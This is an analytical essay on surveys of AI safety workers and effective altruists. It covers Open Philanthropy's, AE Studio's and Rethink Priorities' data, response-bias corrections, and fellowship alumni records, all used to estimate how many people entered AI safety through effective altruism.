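Open Philanthropy ran its survey between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who worked on its community-building grants, explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was meant to help decide which projects to fund. Rose wanted to know what had led promising people into "longtermist priority work", a loose term for whatever Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff thought most important. In practice this mostly meant AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism and neighbouring communities, so the survey covered more than AI safety.

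Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to recommend people. The typical invitee met four conditions:

- They did longtermist priority work or were interested in doing it.
- Staff or advisers expected their career to do a great deal of good.
- Staff or advisers had come to think much more highly of their prospects since mid-2017.
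- They knew EA ideas and communities well enough, or knew somebody there well enough, not to find such personal questions strange.

As a rough test of the second condition, advisers were to imagine that magic was about to bar the person from the field forever, and consider whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. Rose expected advisers to interpret this in different ways. Some advisers also worked at organisations covered by the survey.

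Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) replied, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Respondents could keep a $200 payment or give it to charity, and where possible someone they knew sent the invitation.

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for. Three categories concern AI: technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous group that includes forecasters and other employees of AI companies. The others include broader government policy, community building, research on global priorities, and a large "unclear" category, which reflects how young many respondents were. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest in more than one cause, and Rose found many of the decisions about how to classify them arguable.

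These categories describe where people seemed to be heading, so someone in the technical AI category might still have been a student. Rose reported how people first encountered EA ideas and what had influenced them most for all 217 respondents together, so the results don't show whether technical researchers and policy specialists took different routes into the field.

### The five-point engagement scale

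Open Philanthropy asked respondents how engaged they were with effective altruism and its community, using the same wording as the EA Survey, a much larger survey of the movement's followers.

| Level | What the person reports | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Has heard of EA but does not follow it | None given |
| 2. Mild | Has tried a few articles, podcasts or events | About five hours on the 80,000 Hours website |
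| 3. Moderate | Has followed EA more regularly and sometimes considers its principles in decisions about work or giving | Going to a local group's regular events |
| 4. Considerable | Has followed EA extensively and often considers its principles | Attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup |
| 5. High | Is heavily involved in the community and relies heavily on its principles | Helping to lead a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation |

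The scale has an advantage over asking people whether they are effective altruists, because somebody who dislikes the label can still say that they go to the conferences. But it combines social involvement with belief, and people can have one without the other. A researcher who works at an EA-aligned nonprofit because it has the best local interpretability team fits half of the description of level 5. Someone who left the community years ago but still gives a tenth of their salary to the charities it recommends has no obvious level.

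About 93% of respondents answered the question. Open Philanthropy had chosen them for their promise in AI, biosecurity and similar work, and they were much more engaged in effective altruism than people who took the EA Survey, which samples effective altruists. Rose attributed the difference to the selection process.

Open Philanthropy also asked how satisfied people were with the EA community, not counting neighbouring communities, and told them to skip the question if they had little to do with it. About 90% answered, with a mean of 7.5 out of 10. This response rate also suggests that at least nine in ten respondents had some relationship with the community, though a few may have answered out of politeness.

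### First contact

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how they had first learned of "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a term it coined for the survey. The term covers longtermism, work on global catastrophes and the part of rationalism that concerns improving the world. Someone who had read Bostrom on existential risk but never heard of effective altruism would count as having met these ideas, so the answers are a poor measure of how many respondents entered the field through EA itself.

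According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent was 20 when they first heard of the ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year of first contact was 2015. The survey aimed at people who had become prominent since 2017, but respondents had usually heard of the ideas two to four years before they came to an adviser's attention.

Rose read each person's account and labelled the source. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%) and a central part in roughly 26%. No individual introduced more than two respondents. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were also the most common source, at 16.3%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 12.8%. Rose sometimes gave one respondent several labels, while the EA Survey allowed only one answer each, so the gap between 26% and 16.3% may mean little.

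The smaller differences between the two surveys are even less meaningful. School and university classes had introduced about 4% of Open Philanthropy's respondents and 2% of the EA Survey's. A commenter put the 95% confidence intervals at 2.1% to 7.7% and 1.3% to 2.5%, which overlap.

Thirteen respondents (6%) had found two sets of ideas separately, for example LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. Rose thought the real figure was much higher, because nobody had asked respondents about it. Such people make it hard to say who "entered through EA". A student who worried about AI because of LessWrong, gave money because of GiveWell, and then took a safety job after meeting people who did both could reasonably be counted either way.

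### What had influenced them most

In an open question at the start of the survey, respondents listed everything since their teens that had made them likely to do more good than similar people, then picked the four most important items. The instructions were not to limit answers to the EA community. Together, respondents named 867 top factors, including medical school, conversations with a particular friend, and a generally altruistic character.

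Open Philanthropy judged that 45% to 50% of these factors were clearly related to EA or adjacent ideas. This is a share of factors, and the share of people whom EA influenced could be different. For example, if a respondent listed an EA student group, a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, a supportive mother and natural curiosity, only half of the factors would be related to EA, but EA would clearly have had a large influence. If every respondent had given such a list, the figure would be 50% of factors and 100% of people. If some people had listed only EA factors and the rest none, it would be about 50% of both. The total of 867 fits either case, so the share of people with at least one EA-related factor could be anywhere from a little under half to all.

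A later part of the survey asked about 34 named organisations, written works and discussion platforms. Organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, written works 20% to 30%, and platforms, including local and university groups, 10% to 20%. By several measures the strongest influences were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work on giving inspired the movement. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, did as well on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI's score came largely from its own employees, who credited it with making them more useful.

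The answers depended a good deal on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when they wrote whatever came to mind. EA groups ranked fourth or seventh when respondents chose from the list, and first or joint first when they wrote their own answers. Rose advised readers largely to ignore Open Philanthropy's high rank, partly because the respondents knew that their funder, or possible future funder, could see their names. The same worry applies more weakly to every EA organisation on the list, since a researcher hoping for a grant has some reason to speak well of, for example, an EA conference.

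Respondents were also not very consistent. Rose looked closely at 50 of them and found that about a fifth had named one organisation, work or platform among their top four factors, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list. Recollections of this kind can support the claim that EA groups mattered to many of these people, but not a precise percentage.

### The 2023 repeat

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. The results appear in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker on the team that funds such programmes. Respondents included staff of AI companies, people at technical and policy organisations, and some promising newcomers. The table of influences covers 329 people.

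| Influence named among the top four, unprompted | Share of 329 respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| SERI MATS | 2% |

These figures are shares of people, so they are more useful here than the 2020 shares of factors. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. That figure could overstate or understate the share who entered the field through EA. It can include people who came through a technical programme with an EA-linked funder and had no other contact with the movement, and it can leave out people whose only EA influence was one of Singer's books.

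The grantmaker warns that the sample was ad hoc and came partly from the very organisations whose influence the survey measured. If a student-group network supplies names, for example, the results will favour student groups. The answers also mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. The grantmaker thinks that many more of the people now doing valuable safety work came in through effective altruism before 2023 than since, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

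Two of the career histories in the article illustrate the change. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's EA group and became interested in AI by arguing with friends there. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, met Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat and went to work at Redwood, where he remains. Brewer clearly entered through EA, but Kaufman entered through an AI safety group and would count as an EA entrant only under a definition that included the club's funders or its reading list. The grantmaker hand-picked these histories, so they don't show how common each route is.

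### Why the invitation list rules out a field-wide share

Of the 242 people invited, 90% replied, so the results describe the invitees well. Even if none of the other 25 had any connection with effective altruism, including them would lower a reported share by only a tenth of its value, for example from 90% to 81%. Rose saw no strong pattern in who did not reply, though people on the edge of Open Philanthropy's social circle may have replied a little less often.

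One of the conditions for an invitation was familiarity with EA ideas or a close tie to somebody in the community, so the share of effective altruists among those invited was probably higher than in the field as a whole.

This effect can be large. Suppose a field has 1,000 safety workers, 300 of them effective altruists, and a funder's advisers know half of the effective altruists but only one in twenty of the others. The advisers can then name 150 effective altruists and 35 other people. If everyone they name replies to the survey, 81% of respondents will be effective altruists, compared with 30% of the field.

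Reweighting the replies can't correct this bias, because that works only if the sample includes enough of the underrepresented people and somebody knows how many there are in the field. An academic who had spent ten years on robustness and never met an adviser had almost no chance of being invited, and the few outsiders who were invited were unusual because an adviser knew them. Open Philanthropy weighted its respondents by its guess at the altruistic value of each person's career, which helped it judge its grants but didn't make the sample more representative.

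Respondents were unusual even among effective altruists. Rose found that 44% had taken or were taking an undergraduate degree at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. The survey's design also selected for people who had succeeded, since advisers would rarely have noticed those who tried to enter the field and gave up, or those whom the movement repelled.

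This suited Open Philanthropy's purpose, which was to learn what had helped people like its invitees. The figures are misleading only if used to describe AI safety as a whole.

### AE Studio's open surveys

In early 2024, AE Studio posted two Google Forms, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. It recruited almost all respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses from researchers. AE Studio reports about 250 from effective altruists.

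AE Studio donated $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice for each eligible response. *Survey for alignment researchers*, the recruitment post, offered researchers a choice of safety organisations, while effective altruists could choose charities in other causes. To be eligible, researchers had to have current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Taken literally, the rule for researchers meant that salaried employees of AI companies could not direct a donation.

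By 9 March the surveys had raised roughly $10,000, and AE Studio stopped paying for new responses, as it announced in its post to effective altruists. The researchers' donations came to $3,720, or $40 each for 93 people, so about a quarter of the 125 researchers must have been ineligible, replied too late or skipped the donation.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 250 |
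| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Men | 84% | 60% |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Two or more years in the field or movement | About 40% | About 65% |

The researchers who gave an affiliation named 24 employers and programmes, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research, METR, FAR AI, Carnegie Mellon University and some small, little-known groups. (The published list has 25 entries because AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, appears under both its name and its initials.) One reply was enough to include an organisation, so the list doesn't show how many respondents came from each. Google DeepMind, where McAleese counted 30 technical FTEs a year later, is missing, although some of its staff may have replied without naming it.

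Most of AE Studio's questions were about personality, moral values and opinions about research. The researchers generally thought existing work was not on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, and roughly two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Most did not expect AGI within five years, though they wrongly believed their colleagues did. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work. They also tended to disagree that alignment and more capable AI are incompatible goals.

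The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but predicted that other effective altruists would put AI first. The sampling probably explains some of this, because technical alignment workers were not supposed to take the survey of effective altruists, and people who believe most strongly in AI risk often go to work on it.

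In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a reader pointed out that the results looked different from those of a broader survey of effective altruists. The reply was that the samples differed, because AE Studio had wanted people actively working on a cause, while the other survey had included donors and people who were still deciding.

### The missing question

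According to Berg and colleagues, AE Studio's questionnaire for researchers covered demographics, engagement with the alignment research community and the respondent's role in it, followed by the personality scales and a set of statements about alignment. Their account mentions no question about effective altruism, and AE Studio published no figure for how many of the researchers were effective altruists.

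The discussion on LessWrong supports this reading. One reader said that alignment researchers and effective altruists overlap a lot, and asked how AE Studio had dealt with people who belonged to both groups. A question about EA in the researchers' survey would have answered this, but AE Studio instead pointed to a question in both surveys about involvement in alignment, which the two samples answered very differently. That difference shows that most of the effective altruists surveyed were not alignment researchers, but it doesn't show how many alignment researchers were effective altruists.

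The two sample sizes also don't show what share of the researchers were effective altruists. The 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists answered separate forms, and anyone who was both was supposed to fill in the researchers' form. Anywhere from none to all of the 125 could therefore have been effective altruists.

The political answers are not enough to calculate what share of alignment researchers are effective altruists, because nobody knows how progressive the other researchers are. Overall, 55% of alignment researchers are progressive, compared with 80% of effective altruists. Assuming the 80% figure holds for effective altruists in alignment, they make up half of the researchers if 30% of the others are progressive, but only 17% if 50% of the others are. That assumption may be wrong, since effective altruists who choose alignment may have different politics from those who choose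 global health.

AE Studio published the anonymised answers and its analysis code in the *Alignment survey dashboard*. Readers can filter the samples to test how robust the reported results are, but filtering can't fill in missing answers.

### Were the respondents too junior?

One LessWrong reader, who had started the survey but abandoned it, doubted that it had reached the people that the term "alignment researcher" brings to mind. The reader expected respondents to be junior, often without a full-time job in the field, and to place a low value on their time. The reader suggested that the 18% who said they led an organisation might be running something small or informal, and thought a little-known company would struggle to get candid answers from busy people. The reader acknowledged that all of this was speculation.

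AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and they came from many of the field's best-known organisations. It also disputed the point about time, arguing that a $40 donation for 15 minutes is worth $160 an hour, roughly the rate of somebody earning $330,000 a year. Even a well-paid researcher who planned to give to charity anyway therefore had reason to take part.

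The reply shows that the respondents were not mostly hobbyists, but it doesn't show that they were typical. Since 75% had more than one year's experience and only about 40% had two or more, over a third were in their second year and a quarter in their first. The field was young and growing quickly in 2024, so this mix of experience may be close to normal, but there was no list of researchers to compare it with.

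Seniority seems to affect opinions. A reader who filtered the public data found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. A survey with more senior respondents might therefore have reported noticeably less support.

The same reader wondered whether AI Safety Camp had skewed the sample, because 37 of the 93 donations went to it. AE Studio replied that only a small part of the sample was involved with the camp, and that the camp had publicly said it was short of money, which would attract donations from people with no connection to it.

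AE Studio's calculation that its donation was worth $160 an hour to respondents applies only to people who would otherwise have given the money themselves. One respondent took half an hour over the form, which halves the rate. The donation has little personal value to a researcher who never gives to charity. Effective altruists are much more likely than most people to donate regularly and to read the two forums where AE Studio advertised. If the survey had asked about EA, both facts would probably have raised the EA share it found.

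### Correcting for response bias

A short formula shows how far such a push can go. Let p be the true share of effective altruists in the field, and suppose they are k times as likely as other workers to end up in the survey. In a field of N people, pN are effective altruists and (1 − p)N are not. If the others take part at a rate r, effective altruists take part at a rate kr. The survey then receives krpN replies from effective altruists and r(1 − p)N from everyone else, and the share it finds is

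krpN ÷ (krpN + r(1 − p)N) = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p).

Both N and r cancel out. Doubling the response rate of both groups therefore leaves the error exactly as it was.

With p = 30% and k = 3, the top of the fraction is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the bottom is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so a 30% minority appears in the survey as a 56% majority.

| True share | Survey finds, k = ½ | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
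| 10% | 5% | 18% | 25% | 36% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 70% | 54% | 82% | 88% | 92% |

The column for k = ½ covers the opposite case, in which effective altruists are less likely than others to take part.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the true share from a survey's result. If a survey finds a share q, the true share is q ÷ (q + k(1 − q)). A finding of 56% is consistent with a true share of 56% if k is 1, 39% if k is 2, and about 20% if k is 5. Without an estimate of k, such a finding narrows the range of possible true shares much less than it seems to.

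Two factors multiply to give k: how many times likelier effective altruists are than others to hear about the survey, and how many times likelier they are to answer once they have. If they are twice as likely to see a forum post and one and a half times as likely to respond after seeing it, k is 2 × 1.5 = 3. A high response rate limits only the second factor. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. If half of the invitees were effective altruists, the second factor would be largest if all 121 of them replied, along with 96 of the other 121. It would then be 121 ÷ 96, or about 1.26, which would turn a true 50% into 56%. The first factor is 10 in the invented field where advisers know half of the effective altruists and a twentieth of everyone else.

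Nobody has measured k for AI safety workers. A study could do so by drawing a random sample from paper authors and the people listed on organisations' staff pages, following up until nearly everyone has answered, and comparing the results with those of an ordinary forum survey run at the same time.

### Surveys since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that asked a broad sample of AI safety workers about effective altruism. The most similar recent efforts had other purposes.

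80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked organisations in AI safety what they look for when hiring. Respondents most often recommended BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several said that for jobs outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough background in AI for a talented applicant, or for one with one to three years of relevant experience. This suggests that applicants no longer need long involvement in EA or its forums to get such jobs. But the results record employers' advice and don't describe the people they already employ.

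80,000 Hours has also used the word "census", in *Fill out this census*, for a recruitment database open to everyone who wants to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. An earlier version, for people interested in humanity's long-term prospects, went to more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders. People with secure jobs have much less reason to fill in the form than students who hope to enter the field. In 2026 the form became part of 80,000 Hours' user accounts, which probably ties it more closely to people who already use an EA-linked careers service.

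CaML, a group interested in questions such as what AGI will mean for animals, has polled researchers and forum readers on disputes within alignment. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* presents the poll as a way to start discussion, not as an exhaustive account of the community's views. A follow-up, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, used a panel of 15 "alignment researchers" that included the blogger Scott Alexander and the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo, both of whom a count of technical FTEs would probably exclude.

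## The Effective Altruism Survey: counting from the movement's side

Instead of surveying AI safety workers, one can survey effective altruists and ask what they work on. Effective altruists' share of the AI safety workforce is then the size of the movement times the fraction of its members working on AI safety, divided by the size of that workforce. The EA Survey is the main source for the first two numbers.

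### Who takes the survey

The survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a reference page on the EA Forum. Rethink Priorities now runs it. The survey has no membership list, so it invites anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or has any involvement in the community. The main part takes about ten minutes, and in 2024 one randomly chosen respondent won $1,000 to give to charity.

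In 2024, 29% of respondents reached the survey through a direct email, 19% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. The analysis covers 2,078 people. The 2018 and 2019 surveys each had about 2,500, and a forum reader noticed that the 2024 total was roughly 40% below that of 2022. The number of responses alone can't show whether the movement shrank after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, or whether members were less likely to reply.

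### From respondents to a headcount

To estimate the size of the movement in 2019, Rethink Priorities looked for groups of known size and checked how many of their members had taken the survey.

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of three EA organisations who answered a poll | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| Active EA Forum users | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Regular attenders of local groups | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |

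The rates agree well, although the staff poll was tiny and group organisers probably round their attendance up. These groups consist mostly of people at levels 4 and 5 of the five-point engagement scale, whom Rethink Priorities calls highly engaged. The survey had 926 such respondents, so a 40% response rate implies 926 ÷ 0.4 = 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists.

Less engaged people are harder to count because they have less reason to reply. The survey had about 733 respondents at level 3. If 30% of people at that level replied, there were about 2,440 of them, but if 10% did, there were about 7,330. Rethink Priorities estimated that the whole community, from level 3 up, had around 6,500 people, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000.

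The latest published estimate is in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). Benjamin Todd applied the same method to the 2020 survey and estimated 7,400 active members, 2,600 of them highly engaged, which was growth of about 14% in a year. But in a talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he explained that about the same number of people had reported high engagement in both surveys. The growth came from a lower estimate of the response rate. Lowering that estimate from 40% to 35% is enough to produce 14% growth, and an error of that size is easy to make with groups like those in the table. Todd acknowledged a reasonable chance that the movement had not grown at all in 2020.

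Todd also guessed that about 3% of highly engaged members left each year. With around 300 people joining each year, the group would level off at 10,000, when departures would equal arrivals. He made this projection in October 2021, a year before FTX collapsed.

The 2024 results allow a rough update. The percentages published for highly engaged, less engaged and all respondents imply that about 55% of respondents, or around 1,150 people, were highly engaged. If 40% of highly engaged effective altruists responded, there would be about 2,900 of them in total, and if 30% responded, there would be about 3,800. The lower rate is plausible because only about a quarter of the people who answered in 2022 can be matched to a response in 2024.

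### Where the figure of 450 came from

McAleese estimates that 450 of about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021, but gives no calculation. The most likely source is Todd's table in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which lists 430 of 2,357 people as working on AI. Rounding the total down and the AI figure up would give McAleese's numbers, and would raise AI's share of the movement from 18% to 22.5%.

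Todd's figure of 430 comes from the 2019 survey, which asked people what problems they were working on and let them choose several. Todd scaled the answers of respondents at level 5 so that all the causes added up to 100%, and AI got 18%, the largest share. That share of an estimated 2,300 people is a little over 400.

The scaling makes the 430 lower than the number of people who do some work on AI. For example, if ten people tick AI and five of them also tick movement building, AI has 10 of the 15 ticks, so the method counts two thirds of the ten people, or 6.7, as working on AI. The 430 can still be higher than the number of full-time jobs, because someone who ticks AI may work on it only one afternoon a week.

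In October 2021, Todd corrected the article, which had described the 2,300 people as level 5 alone when they were levels 4 and 5 together. Rethink Priorities had estimated only 1,140 people at level 5, and 18% of them is about 205. Todd had checked the answers of people at level 4 and found them very similar to those at level 5, so 430 is still a fair estimate of how many people at both levels would have said they worked on AI. That estimate is based on the equivalent of about 80 respondents, which is 18% of the 456 at level 5.

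### A share above 100%

McAleese's tables add up to 363 safety workers in 2022. Dividing 430 by 363 puts effective altruists' share of the field at 118%, which is lower than the 150% from dividing 450 by 300 but still impossible.

The problem is worse because the 430 describes 2019, although McAleese's list assigns it to 2021. If the field grew at 28% a year, the rate in McAleese's 2022 model for technical researchers, a workforce of 363 in 2022 would have been only about 170 in 2019. The survey's count of effective altruists working on AI safety would then be two and a half times the entire AI safety workforce.

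One explanation is that many of the 430 worked on AI for only part of the week. A reader commenting on the forum copy of 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?* raised this objection about movement building, where many respondents were volunteers who ran a local group in their spare time. The reader would have cut that category by about half, but thought the problem was more or less unique to it. Another commenter noted that scaling the answers does not remove generalists whose work only touches on a cause. A researcher who compares many global problems and spends a month a year on AI could truthfully tick the box.

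Many others were probably still training. 80,000 Hours reports that in the 2020 survey, about twice as many people were focused on building skills and credentials as on immediate impact. If that ratio held among the 430, about 143 were past the preparatory stage. The true number is probably higher, because people who say they work on a cause are less likely than other members to be preparing for a later career. McAleese's count also includes some doctoral students and trainees, so removing everyone in training from the survey figure would remove some people McAleese counted.

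Support staff and community builders could account for another part of the discrepancy. An office manager at a safety institute or someone who runs a student group on AI risk would reasonably tick AI, but Hilton's count of 400 excludes both. Adding Hilton's separate estimate for support workers would bring the field to 1,200, though that estimate is so uncertain that these workers could explain all of the discrepancy or almost none of it.

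The counts of the field also missed people. Adding the organisations that McAleese's first list left out raises the 2022 total from 363 to between 450 and 630, depending on how quickly their staff grew.

Finally, the survey figure is accurate only if effective altruists in AI safety were as likely to reply as other effective altruists. They may have been more likely to, because many people in the field read the forums where the survey circulated. If 60% of them replied, the estimate falls from 430 to 287.

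| Correction, applied alone | Effective altruists in AI safety | Field in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 363 | 118% |
| Respondents gave AI half their time on average | 215 | 363 | 59% |
| Two thirds were still preparing | 143 | 363 | 39% |
| 60% of those in AI safety replied, not 40% | 287 | 363 | 79% |
| Add organisations missing from McAleese's list | 430 | 450 to 630 | 68% to 96% |
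| Add support staff to Hilton's count | 430 | 1,200 | 36% |

Each correction alone would bring the share below 100%, and several probably apply at once. But the table compares a 2019 survey with a 2022 workforce. When both figures are for 2019, adding the missing organisations no longer brings the share below 100%, because at 28% annual growth a field of 450 to 630 people in 2022 would have had only 215 to 300 in 2019. Unless there were hundreds of support staff, most of the error must be in the figure of 430.

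Employment data support the same conclusion. About 260 respondents to the 2019 survey said they worked at an EA organisation, and Todd scaled this up to 650 employees across every cause, including global health charities. If 18% of them worked on AI, that would be about 120 people. The other 310 people would have needed jobs at companies, universities or elsewhere, at a time when few such jobs existed. Many of them seem more likely to have been students, volunteers or people with only a partial interest in AI.

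There were still reasons to expect a high EA share at the time. In the 80,000 Hours talk, Todd argued that effective altruism could hire outsiders for global health work, but that AI alignment had hardly any existing field to hire from and needed people who were "really into the ideas themselves". A commenter on the allocation article made a similar point, that global health had a huge workforce outside the movement and AI risk did not. This is a good argument about 2019, when anyone working on the problem had probably encountered the movement, but it weakens as the field grows. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the 2025 total at about 1,100 FTEs. Dividing 450 by that total gives 41%, which looks more reasonable than 150% but combines a numerator from 2019 with a denominator from 2025.

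### Careers and causes in 2024

The published results of the 2024 survey do not include how many respondents were working on AI safety, so they do not provide a newer numerator. They cover what kind of career respondents were pursuing and, separately, which causes they thought most important.

| | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly do good by working full time on an important cause | 29% | 42% | 12% |
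| Mainly do good by giving | 27% | 17% | 38% |
| Career strategy is research | 19% | 22% | 14% |
| Career strategy is government and policy | Not given | 13% | 7% |

Another 26% of all respondents were mainly building skills for later impact, and 23% were students. The research category includes people who study malaria or the welfare of farmed fish, so it can't be used as a count of technical AI safety researchers. Policy careers also cover several subjects, including AI, pandemics and foreign aid.

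Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 respondents. AI risk tied for first with global health and poverty. About 70% rated each a top or near-top priority, and 35% chose "top priority" for AI, compared with 30% for global health. AI's rating has risen steadily since Rethink Priorities first asked about it, and highly engaged respondents rated it higher than others did.

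These answers allow a rough estimate of how many highly engaged effective altruists worked on AI. If there were 2,900 of them and 42% mainly worked full time on an important cause, about 1,200 did so across all causes. About 220 of those would have worked on AI if the share was 18%, as in the 2019 answers, or about 430 if it was 35%, the share who called AI a top priority. Assuming a response rate of 30% would raise both estimates by a third, to about 290 and 570.

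These figures all leave out less engaged members, 12% of whom also said that full-time work was their main way of doing good. The 35% is a weak guide to what jobs people hold, because respondents could call more than one cause a top priority, and someone who thinks AI matters most may be a nurse or a tax lawyer who gives money to safety research. Adding a question that asks full-time workers which cause they work on would remove most of this guesswork.

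### How respondents first heard of effective altruism

Of the 2024 respondents, 17.9% first heard about effective altruism from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. The forum LessWrong was the leading source in 2014, at 39.1%, but its share has since fallen below 10%. When asked which of several influences had been important in getting them involved, 59% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists.

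Sources that sent people to the survey had a larger share of these answers as a result. When Rethink Priorities excluded everyone who had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours, the proportion who had first heard of effective altruism there fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding those who came from Astral Codex Ten cut that blog's share from 8.4% to 4.6%. The ranking barely changed.

The answers describe how people entered the movement, which can happen after they start working on AI safety. An interpretability researcher who first hears of effective altruism from a colleague would appear under "personal contact", though the movement played no part in their choice of field. A philosophy student who hears of it from a friend and then switches to AI policy would get the same label, but only the student counts as having entered AI safety through effective altruism.

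### Leavers and people who never joined

The survey is open to former members, but they have little reason to take it. Lena, the hypothetical researcher who joined an EA student group in 2019 and later dropped the label, would probably ignore the email, so the survey can't easily measure how many people like her there are. When Rethink Priorities tried to match the 2022 respondents to the 2024 data, three quarters couldn't be matched. They could have left the movement, skipped the 2024 survey or given a different email address. The political climate may further reduce replies to later surveys. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, which came well after the 2024 survey closed.

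The survey leaves out people who never joined the effective altruism movement, even if the movement funds their salaries. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours allocation article, who had worked with animal welfare groups funded by Open Philanthropy, guessed that under 10% of employees at many of the larger groups engaged with any EA material outside animal welfare, and that far fewer filled in the survey. No equivalent estimate exists for AI safety organisations. If the field hired 1,000 engineers with no interest in effective altruism, effective altruists' share of the workforce would fall sharply, but the survey results would stay the same.

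## Training programmes as a record of how people enter

The EA Survey shows how people came into the effective altruism movement, but not how they came into AI safety. People join training programmes at about the time they enter AI safety. For every applicant, including those it rejects, a programme has a name, a description of their background, and an email address it can use to ask later what they went on to do. These records also include people whom no funder's adviser knows and who never read the EA Forum.

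Most of the useful records come from fellowships, which typically give newcomers about three months of supervised research or a work placement. MATS is the largest, and Anthropic also runs one. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's take people at an earlier stage. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes select and produce researchers, so operations managers and campaigners are less likely to appear in these records. According to the spring 2026 review of hiring, the best way in for such people was through personal connections. If so, they may have closer ties to effective altruism than the fellows do.

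### Clay's 647 fellows

The largest public dataset is from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job. The table lists the six largest fellowships.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Had done another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
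| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Altogether 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. People seem to go on from ERA to other programmes, while they tend to reach MATS later. Clay counted 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, a remote research programme, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA. Some of this overlap is deliberate, since MATS advises would-be applicants to try SPAR, PIBBSS or a technical boot camp first.

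Clay was surprised that so few fellows had done an earlier fellowship, and concluded that programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual stream. The true share with an earlier fellowship is probably higher, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. The result also doesn't show how many fellows came through effective altruism, since a student who ran an EA group for three years and then went straight to MATS would count as coming from outside the stream.

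Clay's best-known figure is that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced it quickly during a summer project, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging by eye, without a formal definition, who worked in the field. Clay calls the result directional. In reply to a question, Clay estimated that about 30 alumni (4.5%) worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

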